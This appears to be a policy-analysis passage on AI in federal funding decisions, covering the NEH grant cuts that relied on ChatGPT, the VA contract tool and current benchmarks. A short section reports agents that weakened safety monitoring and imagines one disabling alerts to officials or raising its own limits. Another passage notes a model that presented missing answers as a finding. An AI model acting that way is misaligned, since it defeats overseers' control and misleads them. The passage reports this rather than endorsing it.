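Broderick's reasons followed on March 10. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families*, he found that the letters were final agency action with immediate legal consequences. He also found that HHS had probably acted arbitrarily, because it gave no reasoned explanation beyond vague concerns about fraud, and that it had not followed the procedures the three programs' laws require. The states had also accused HHS of punishing them for their politics and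 violating the separation of powers, but they won the injunction on these administrative law grounds.

The Supreme Court's foreign aid order cast doubt on private suits over impoundment, but the states could rely on the procedures in each program's own law. A recipient whose money an AI system had stopped would probably want to rely on such a law too, if one existed.

If AI had ordered this freeze, the freeze would have failed for the same reasons, and also because the law gives the secretary the power to find a state out of compliance and does not authorize a program to do so. Secretary Kennedy's signature would have fixed only that last defect. HHS would still have needed evidence about each state, notice, an opportunity for a hearing, and an explanation that addressed the state's response.

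AI could have supplied some of the evidence that HHS lacked, for example by comparing child-care centers' attendance records with the payments they received. The hearing would still have been necessary because, even if every mismatch were genuine, the state might have shown that it had already recovered the money or that the problem was confined to a few providers. If the real reason was that the president no longer wanted to fund the programs, evidence of fraud would have been irrelevant, and he would have needed to ask Congress for a rescission.

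The software would also have had to stop when a court ordered a halt. Broderick (2026) ordered HHS to lift the restrictions immediately and to notify its employees and anyone acting with them. Employees can read such a notice, but if a payment system applies the restrictions, someone has to change its settings and check that no other rule still blocks the same states.

Even when people are in charge, it can be difficult to find out what is holding up the money. Six days after the injunction, the states complained that they still couldn't draw their cash assistance money for the quarter. HHS replied that OMB hadn't yet released the money for any state, and that officials "cannot withhold funds that they do not have". The money became available later that month. Colorado Politics reported that HHS still hadn't produced the internal documents the states had requested when it withdrew the freeze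 and its demand for eligibility data in July. If software had imposed the freeze, those documents would have had to include its instructions and a record of who had changed them.

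## The cancelled humanities grants: who is answerable when AI output drives a cut

The humanities grant terminations of April 2025 involved AI, unlike the child-care freeze. Before the terminations, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT about the grants, and a lawsuit later revealed what they asked and how they used the answers. Over three days, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). The NEH is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museum exhibits and teaching in subjects such as history and literature.

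Three scholarly associations sued, and so did the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, with seven people who had lost grants. On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that all the terminations were unlawful. She also rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT.

### How NEH usually awards and ends grants

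Under NEH's governing law, a Senate-confirmed chair awards the grants after advice from a council of 26 private citizens who know the humanities well. Panels of experts and NEH's staff assess each application before the council sees it. Adam Wolfson, a longtime NEH official, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90% of the time. He could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, and his examples involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

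In January and February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". He also told agency heads to review their existing grants in consultation with DOGE. Each order applied only as far as the law allowed.

### From staff ratings to termination notices

NEH's own staff first reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable, depending on how closely it seemed to involve the subjects in the orders. The ratings alone did not terminate any grants, and Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair at the time, testified that the aim was to find grants to consider terminating.

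Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or run a grant program before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million left to pay, which he thought the government could "presumably" claw back.

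NEH sent the two men its staff ratings the next day, and they added more grants to the list. They looked at the short description in the spreadsheet, the size of the grant and whether any money remained. Cavanaugh testified that they read none of the applications.

Fox then turned to grants the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it.

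Almost any work of history has some connection to culture or identity, so a question containing the words "at all" was likely to produce many false positives. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, with an explanation that only summarized the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for preserving old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, because this would share "valuable cultural heritage".

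McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is a guess, and the wording of the question is enough to explain most of these answers. A clerk given the same instructions and short descriptions might have made many of the same mistakes, so the answers are weak evidence about AI's judgment in general. The tool DOGE used to review veterans' contracts is better evidence.

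Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets that marked each grant yes or no and gave a "DEI Rationale". DOGE presented these spreadsheets to McDonald without telling him how Fox had produced the rationales. McDonald testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT and didn't think AI was a suitable way to choose which grants to terminate.

McDonald could see, however, that some of the rationales made no sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that DOGE should spare any grant whose rationale showed no connection to DEI. But in the same email he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. A day earlier, Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to hurry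 McDonald along.

Fox sent the termination notices from an email account outside NEH. They ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", which McDonald had allowed DOGE to use but had not typed himself. On April 3 Fox reported that 1,208 notices to organizations had gone out that night. The version McMahon reproduces cites the president's agenda and says exceptional circumstances made the usual notification impossible. It mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

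Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, lost a $60,000 grant four weeks before it was due to start. She said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to do the work.

### What ChatGPT decided and what people decided

ChatGPT worked at level 2 at most, because it could only offer an answer and a reason. No grant ended until someone put it on a list and sent a letter. If Fox had not acted on the answers, the grantees would have kept their money. ChatGPT did not make these decisions on its own, so the case provides no direct evidence of how a system at level 4 or 5 would perform.

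People also made the choices that mattered most. Fox chose the tool, wrote the question and treated a yes as a reason to end a grant. DOGE marked 1,057 of the terminated grants as DEI. It ended more than 300 others without that mark because they dated from the Biden administration, so ChatGPT's answers about DEI can't have been the reason for those cuts. McMahon doesn't estimate how many grants would have survived if Fox hadn't used ChatGPT, but the number may be small, given how few DOGE spared.

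ChatGPT may have mattered mainly because it made the cuts look reasoned. It wrote one-sentence justifications for cutting grants that NEH's staff had found irrelevant to the president's orders, and McDonald then had to argue against them. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. That could be automation bias, but Fox defended several of ChatGPT's answers under oath, so he may have agreed with them.

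A rule requiring prior approval would not have been enough to prevent this. NEH already had an official with the legal power to decide, and his name was on the letters. He objected to some of the terminations but couldn't stop them because he believed the decision belonged to DOGE.

### Why the terminations were unlawful

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, and only one of them has much to do with AI.

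DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, so the terminations would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application himself. Congress gave NEH's chair control of the agency's funding, and no statute gives DOGE a say in it. The president's orders made DOGE staff only advisers to agency heads, and in another case the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he was the "final decider", but he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cut others, and his own email contradicted his claim. NEH's chief information officer had told one grantee that DOGE canceled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

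The grant terminations also violated the First Amendment. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may limit what a program pays for. But NEH pays private scholars to express their own views, and its grant terms require a disclaimer saying so. When the government funds private speech in this way, it can't take the money back because it dislikes the opinion. The judge found that DOGE had done this by ending grants that seemed to favor DEI, and that it had also penalized people for a perceived association with the Biden administration. Congress had not ruled out the subjects DOGE objected to. NEH's governing law directs the agency to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

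A more accurate model would not have helped the government here, because it would only have identified the disfavored opinions more reliably. The First Amendment protects grantees whether or not ChatGPT classified their work correctly. McMahon wrote that the label's accuracy didn't matter, because the label itself marked a grant for termination.

The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against treating people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a reading program for veterans and others in West Texas. It also answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War. Fox agreed, and when a lawyer asked why, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

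The government may classify people by race only for a compelling reason, and only as far as that reason requires. In this case it cited merit, less waste and an end to preferential treatment. The judge found no evidence that DOGE had compared any grants on merit, and wrote that concerning Black people doesn't make a study of the civil rights movement wasteful.

The equal protection ground has the clearest implications for AI. Fox's prompt did not mention race, religion or sex. He asked a vague question, did nothing to keep those characteristics from determining the answers, and then used the answers. An agency could make the same mistake with software that acts alone, and might discover it only after the money had stopped. But the claim was easier to prove here than it might be elsewhere, because Fox's keyword list named several of the groups.

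McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", meaning badly reasoned or unsupported by evidence, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear that claim and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. Courts usually ask this question about agency decisions, and future cases are likely to raise it. She harshly criticized Fox's method, but she didn't hold that asking a chatbot an undefined question is in itself an unlawful way to choose grants. An NEH chair who used the same method to look for, say, projects that had missed their deadlines would present a new case.

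### Whether the government could blame ChatGPT

As McMahon describes it, the government suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. In the milder lines she quotes from its brief, the government says that Fox "only used ChatGPT" to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform" the rationale. That could also mean that ChatGPT played a small part and people did the rest.

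The argument fails because the decision was plainly people's if they did the rest, and ChatGPT was still "the Government's chosen instrument" if it did the classifying. DOGE chose ChatGPT, wrote the prompt and set the test, and Fox then pasted ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the lists of grants to end. McMahon compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing cases that a chatbot made up. Courts punish those lawyers even if they blame ChatGPT. She wrote that once the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

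That principle would probably cover much of what an autonomous system does. An agency that let software terminate grants would still have chosen the software and told it what to look for. But no employee would have copied an answer onto a list, so the agency could say that nobody had adopted the result. Australia's tax office won a similar argument about its computer-generated letter. McMahon wrote that the government can't treat AI output as the act of an "independent, intervening actor", which counts against this defense. However, she was writing about output that people had adopted, and another court could limit her words to that situation.

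It would also be harder to prove why an autonomous system had acted. Some of the most damaging evidence in this case came from Fox's testimony, but lawyers can't put a program under oath, so they would have to rely on its instructions and its log. The log in this case was unusually useful because the spreadsheet included a written reason for every yes, which many human reviewers don't provide. If the program had been given a broader goal than answering Fox's question, the reasons it recorded might not have been the real ones.

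The ruling has consequences for the government but few for the people involved. Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain themselves under oath, and the court undid their work. The plaintiffs sued them in their official capacities, so the judgment doesn't make either man pay anything.

### How ChatGPT's role came to light

When McMahon first ruled on the case, in July 2025, the evidence before her included nothing about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's role. She found that the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech, but that they hadn't shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later, with the full record, she ruled for them on that claim too.

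An agency that has to defend a decision in court must normally produce everything its decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents, all from NEH. The documents didn't show who had chosen the grants or how, and they included nothing about keyword searches or AI.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judge ruled in December 2025 that this record was incomplete and had to include material from DOGE and other agencies, such as a shared spreadsheet at the center of the review. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld another 96 as privileged, and the judge ordered it to hand those over too. In her final opinion, McMahon found that the government had not searched in good faith at first and that the court had been misled about whether the original record was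 complete.

Some of the evidence may be permanently lost, because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs said Cavanaugh used it to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of terminated grants, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McMahon criticized the practice but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hinder the lawsuit.

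The plaintiffs posted videos of the officials' testimony on YouTube, and the government asked the court to have them removed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge had the videos taken down briefly, then allowed them back, partly because they showed public officials discussing their official work.

The government produced the additional documents about eight months after the first lawsuit, and only because national organizations with experienced lawyers had pressed for them. A small museum could not have learned from its letter that a chatbot had supplied the reason, which even the acting chair didn't know, and it probably couldn't have afforded to find out. The power to sue is therefore a weak safeguard unless agencies must disclose their use of AI when they make the decision. A notice that quoted the prompt and ChatGPT's answer would have let the Albany foundation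 point out the mistake the same day.

### The government's defense and the appeal

The government had better arguments than the one about ChatGPT. It said that a newly elected administration may change what public money pays for, and that DOGE and NEH were carrying out the president's orders and cutting discretionary spending. Federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, to the extent the law allows. The government also doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld abortion-related restrictions on federally funded family-planning projects.

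McMahon accepted much of this for future grants. A new administration may set its own priorities within the limits of NEH's governing law, and her order leaves the agency free to act on lawful, individual grounds. She objected that people with no authority over NEH's grants had ordered existing ones cancelled because of their viewpoint. In *Rust*, by contrast, Congress itself had written the underlying restriction.

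Two parts of her ruling look more open to challenge. One is that she settled who had made the decisions without a trial, although McDonald had testified that he made them. Judges normally leave conflicting testimony for a trial. She relied on an exception for testimony that the rest of the evidence clearly contradicts, and McDonald's "it's your decision" email strongly supports using it.

The other question is whether the case was in the right court. The government says that disputes over terminated grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court's 2025 order on NIH's grants gave that position some support. McMahon answered that these plaintiffs based their claims on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority rather than on their grant agreements, and wanted her to cancel the terminations, not award them money. She added that the Court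 of Federal Claims can't hear free speech claims, so the government's position could leave the plaintiffs without a court. The government's lawyers concentrated on a similar argument in the appeal over Harvard's terminated grants, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

On July 6, 2026, the government appealed the humanities ruling to the federal appeals court in New York. The appeal was still pending in late August, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket.

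The plaintiffs called the ruling a "complete victory", and the head of the Authors Guild said it would watch to make sure every grant was restored, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The order requires the government to withdraw the notices and bars it from using the terminations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it doesn't require NEH to pay anyone immediately. Grantees who want to enforce payment may need to file a second lawsuit, in the Court of Federal Claims.

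If the appeals court decides that the whole case belonged there, it could overturn the ruling without considering whether the government is responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

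## How well AI judges what should be funded

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers better evidence of what AI can do than the humanities grants do. In March 2025, a DOGE engineer there built an AI tool that read contracts and listed those the department could cancel. Reporters later obtained the code. Some of the tool's failures came from using an old model, so tests of newer models matter as much as what happened in 2025.

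### Matching facts, applying rules and judging worth

The easiest task in checking public spending is looking up a fact, such as whether a payee's name appears in official death records. An ordinary database can do this without a language model, and the answer is as reliable as the records.

Applying a rule to documents is harder, though the documents usually contain the answer. To decide whether the roofer's invoice fits the grant, software has to find the right contract, check for amendments and determine whether HUD agreed to fund the work billed.

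Judging worth means deciding whether a contract is essential or a research project deserves its money. Documents can help with that decision but aren't enough to make it, because it depends on what would happen without the money and how much that would matter. There is also no set of correct answers to test an AI model against, so researchers can only compare its judgments with people's, and people disagree.

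### The tool that marked veterans' contracts "munchable"

ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported on the VA tool in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the tool, was a software engineer and entrepreneur with no experience in government or health care and no formal training in AI. He started at the VA on March 17 and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have needed to review more than 2,500 a day.

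The tool used an OpenAI model first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to determine whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both times, the model was given only the first 10,000 characters of the document, which contain little more than a summary.

The prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag DEI work, as well as services the VA could easily perform itself. It didn't define DEI or what made a consultant "necessary". The model also had to assess whether prices were reasonable without other prices for comparison. Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after earlier runs, but ProPublica found that the revisions made in response to errors addressed only contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly.

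The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the contracts by value would have revealed the repeated figure.

Some of its reasons were no better. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". For another contract, it marked every field "not found", assumed the work was administrative and flagged it anyway. That contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, which the contract's text describes as critical safety devices.

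This was a level 2 tool because it recommended cancellations and people decided whether to make them. Lavingia said he gave the list to VA employees and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said VA staff later corrected those in the contract values. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

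The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of them were on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Even if the tool had flagged all 600, the VA would by then have kept more than two-thirds of the contracts on the list. Reviewers may have caught many of the tool's mistakes, but outsiders can't check whether they did. Two senators who asked the VA's inspector general to investigate said the department's list of cancelled contracts was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", ProPublica reported.

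### An old model, poor instructions and missing information

The tool processed so little text because it ran on an older model. Lavingia said he had to use one that the VA already had under contract. OpenAI had other models that accepted more than 50 times as much text, and one of those could have processed enough to reach the explanation of what the ceiling lifts were for.

Model errors explain only some of the invented contract values. Sometimes the model picked an irrelevant number off the page, which a better model would do less often. In other cases the tool gave it an outdated version of the contract, so even a model that read perfectly would have returned the wrong amount. Lavingia used the model to extract values that he could have looked up in public databases such as USASpending.

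The model flagged the internet contracts because its instructions were poor. It took them literally, and internet service isn't direct patient care. A new employee with the same instructions would have known something about hospitals and might have asked how one would work without an internet connection. Not every wrong flag came from poor instructions, since the model also labeled many audit and compliance contracts "soft services" and flagged them, contrary to the prompt.

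Other errors occurred because the model had no information about which contracts federal law required or which jobs VA staff had time to take over. It flagged more than 500 contracts for work the prompt listed as easy to bring in-house, although the VA had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting around 80,000 jobs, neither of which a contract would have mentioned.

The VA could have given the model its staffing data, but no data could settle whether the gene sequencer was worth its maintenance bill. That judgment depends on how much the department values cancer research compared with everything else it could buy, but the prompt presented it as a rule to apply.

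### What AI can do in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its own employees do and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard.

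The pattern of errors is more useful here than the averages. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that require judgment. Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The VA tool made a similar mistake when it treated missing details as evidence that the ceiling-lift contract didn't matter.

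Epoch's staff don't review grants, so tests that use financial records are more relevant to funding decisions. One of them, AA-AnalystAgent, includes a task to calculate California Medicaid's spending on medical transport from the program's expenditure reports. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts.

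That is a strict measure, because one wrong answer in five counts as a failure. Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. An agency would need to know whether the errors vary between attempts. If they do, it can run each check several times and send disagreements to an official, but repeating a check won't reveal an error the model makes every time.

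Long searches through files are harder still. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but deliberately leaves out government (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). One finance task requires searching about 2,000 files on a fictional company takeover. When the benchmark came out on November 2, nearly every model scored zero on finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Newer models have come out since. The tasks are far longer than checking an invoice, so the result is a better guide to whether AI could investigate a whole grant program by itself than to whether it could check one invoice.

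Low scores can also go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%.

Auditing research has well-designed tests but provides less evidence about current models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the 1,102 tasks in *FinAuditing* from real company filings, and the average task contains more than ten times as much text as the VA tool read. *FinVerBench* (2026) plants errors of known sizes in financial statements and also tests models on clean statements. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 900 financial documents, but the models they name include GPT-4o, which is more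 than two years old.

*AuditFraudBench* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can catch a dishonest recipient. Models read filings from companies that US securities regulators took action against, then try to find the true source of the reported results, spot misleading explanations and classify the misconduct. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning weren't consistently better than others. Most of the models tested were small, though, so a leading model from late 2026 might do much better.

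Even an AI system that correctly decides which payments to hold needs to explain its decisions correctly. *FinVerBench* cites a 2025 study in which models could identify errors in financial statements but struggled to explain them or cite the relevant accounting standard. If a system correctly held a housing authority's funding but gave the wrong reason, the authority might spend a week fixing the wrong document.

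### A test on real contract bids

An unusually well-documented procurement case comes from the Army's White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where TRAX International lost a contract worth about $450 million and sued. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) reports that TRAX called one weakness the Army recorded in its proposal "a classic AI hallucination" because it contained made-up references to the proposal. The Government Accountability Office had already agreed that the Army was wrong to record the weakness but thought the error was harmless.

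An Army analyst had run three of the actual proposals through an AI platform called FAST TRACK to see whether the Army could use it in future competitions. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, the government said the evaluation board had looked at one of the resulting reports and found it neither "useable" nor a "reliable tool". The Court of Federal Claims made the Army hand over the reports. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* explains that the court noted that parts of the Army's own evaluation were nearly identical to one of them, but rejected TRAX's challenge in September 2026 because the company hadn't connected the AI to the errors.

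The board's low opinion of the platform is some evidence against it, since the board's members knew the proposals well. But the government had an interest in playing down the AI reports once TRAX had sued, which weakens that evidence. The overlap in wording also suggests that somebody may have found the output useful enough to copy. A much better test would be to compare the platform's ratings with those of evaluators who hadn't seen them, but nobody has published such a comparison.

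Even a good comparison between AI and human experts would be a limited test of how well AI judges a grant's worth. Human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, according to Under30CEO. If two experts disagree about a grant, no one can measure whether a model that sides with one of them is wrong.

### Which of the 2025 failures better models would fix

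| What went wrong at the VA | Main cause | With a leading model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool read only the first 10,000 characters | Old model | Fixed |
| It invented contract values | Old model, and no lookup in public databases | Less common, but a lookup is still safer |
| It flagged internet service | Vague instructions | Less likely, though the model would have to guess what officials meant |
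| It flagged a contract it had no details about | Missing text, and no referral to a person | Less likely, but GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake |
| It assumed VA staff could take over the work | Missing information | Not fixed until the agency supplies staffing data |
| It decided which work was essential | A choice about priorities | Not fixed, because accuracy can't settle it |

Better models help most with reading and least with deciding what the VA should value. They may not even be better at working out what an official wants. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user meant, though this is one commentator's assessment of one model. A highly capable model could still misunderstand "wasteful" and apply that mistake to 76,000 contracts.

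### Recipients who forge documents or change their wording

These tests mostly assume that the people supplying documents are honest. But recipients have a strong reason to mislead a system that controls their money. They can do so more easily when they supply the evidence themselves, as with an invoice, than when a government office supplies it, as with a death record.

In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between federal agencies and contractors, dismissed a claim of about $4.23 million against the VA as a penalty for doctored financial statements. Venergy, a construction management company, had brought the claim over a contract the VA had terminated. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that a VA expert couldn't reconcile Venergy's audited statements with information the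 department already had. The VA alleged that someone had covered parts of three years' statements with electronic white boxes, hiding details of the company's contracts and earnings. The board said that if the VA had missed this, it would have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

The evidence that AI was involved is weak. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who was enthusiastic about the AI tool Grok could have used the executive's PDF-editing account, but the executive didn't know whether that person had altered anything. Covering text with a white box doesn't require AI. The case is better evidence of how investigators catch a forgery. They caught this one by comparing one set of records with another, which software could do for every claim.

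Forgers can use AI to make their records match. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Washington Technology that detecting AI-made fraud now depends on whistleblowers or on fakes obvious enough for a person to spot, and that it will get harder. HUD's planned tool would collect invoices, contracts and proof of payment, all from the grantee. If someone generated all three to match, an AI model comparing them would find no discrepancies, however capable it was. HUD would need evidence the grantee doesn't control, such as the bank's record of the payment or an inspector's photograph of the completed work.

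Recipients can also change how they describe honest work. Lavingia published his code in late March 2025, and VA contractors soon contacted him to ask why they had lost contracts or how to keep them. ProPublica doesn't report that any of them reworded a document, though adding "direct patient care" to the first page would have been easy. Rewording is better documented at the CDC, where staff draft funding notices to get past HHS's word screen and advise applicants to be just as careful.

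A clinic may replace "harm reduction" with "overdose prevention" in its application without changing its program. A keyword screen then penalizes applicants who don't know which words to avoid, often small organizations without a professional grant writer. A newer model could recognize that the two phrases mean much the same thing, but it would still have to rely on the clinic's own description of its work.

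Publishing the criteria works better when AI checks payments than when it judges worth. If HUD announces that it will hold any amount above the contract price, the simplest way to avoid a hold is to bill the right amount. But every contractor will describe its work as essential if the VA announces that it will cancel contracts that aren't. An agency that relies on AI to judge worth therefore has a reason to keep its prompt secret, even though recipients need to see it to challenge a bad decision.

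### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An AI agent that can operate a payment system might take actions nobody asked for, while a model that only labels contracts can at worst mislabel them. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agency's agent might similarly treat an instruction to clear a backlog of suspicious claims as permission to raise its own limit on holds or switch off the alert that tells an official about those holds.

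Even agents that stay within their task can make expensive mistakes. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, gives agents everyday errands in a simulated workspace that includes receipts, outdated information and phishing messages. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Across the benchmark, about 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. An agency that checked only whether the right contractor got paid would miss those failures, so it would also need to check what else the agent had changed.

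## What it costs to stop money wrongly, and to let it go wrongly

Any check on payments will sometimes let an improper payment through and sometimes stop a legitimate one. Officials often treat stopping a legitimate payment as the safer mistake, because they can release held money later but may never recover money that has gone out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer in 2026 that retrieving money once it has left is "very, very difficult", according to KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals*.

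That reasoning fits a payment to a dead person much better than it fits a program that people depend on. If it held for every payment, even a badly chosen stop would do little lasting harm. An agency would then have a strong reason to let software act on its own to hold anything doubtful, or even freeze a whole program, and to establish the facts afterward.

### What the government loses by paying

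GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, or about 3% to 7% of its obligations. No reliable government-wide estimate existed before.

Nobody can count undetected fraud, so GAO estimated it from data on confirmed and suspected fraud at 12 agencies that account for about 90% of federal obligations. Much of the data came from the agencies' inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who investigate fraud. GAO used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. The range covers the middle 90% of the results, and GAO says the true figure could lie outside it.

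GAO's estimate uses data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, which include the pandemic, when emergency programs paid out huge sums. It leaves out tax fraud and any state or local fraud that federal authorities never investigated. GAO also warns against applying the 3% to 7% range to a single agency or program, so HUD can't use it to work out how many of its own grantees are cheating. OMB disagreed with the estimate, and GAO stands by it. The estimate is good evidence that the losses are very large, but it is almost no help in judging whether a particular payment is fraudulent.

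GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that agencies separately estimated about $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, $24 billion more than the year before. Most of the total was overpayments. The two estimates aren't comparable. Improper payments include those with too little paperwork for a reviewer to judge, so some of the $186 billion may have gone to the right people in the right amounts. But the reviews cover only some programs, and they check whether documents are present, not whether they are forged.

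### Treasury's screening of 1.1 billion payments

Treasury now checks payments against death records before sending them. In fiscal 2026 it screened more than 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7 trillion and returned about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Screens 1.1 Billion Payments to Catch Errors Early*. That is roughly one payment in 81,000.

A match stops a payment temporarily, but the agency it came from still decides whether to pay. Treasury explained in July that it sends such payments back to the agencies, which review them before any money goes out. In written testimony to the House in January, Miskell (2026) said Treasury was developing better risk indicators to help agencies interpret screening results and act on them.

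Treasury's screening system works by matching records, and its biggest improvement came from better records. The system used to rely on a death file that left out deaths reported by the states. When Treasury got the complete file, with more than 142 million records, matches rose by 139%, according to Federal News Network's *The quiet revolution in federal payment integrity* (2026). In 2024, the first full year, Treasury prevented or recovered $113.5 million in improper payments, about 23 times what the pilot cost. The article is an admiring commentary by a former federal watchdog official, but its figures are good evidence in the program's favor.

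Even so, the $175 million returned in fiscal 2026 is less than a tenth of 1% of GAO's lowest fraud estimate. Most people who defraud the government are alive, and catching them requires less certain evidence, some of which Treasury has begun to use. Cohen reports in *Treasury says it screened 1.1 billion federal payments worth $3.7 trillion* that checks on who owns a recipient's bank account became fully operational on September 30. A legitimate benefit paid into a spouse's account might fail such a check.

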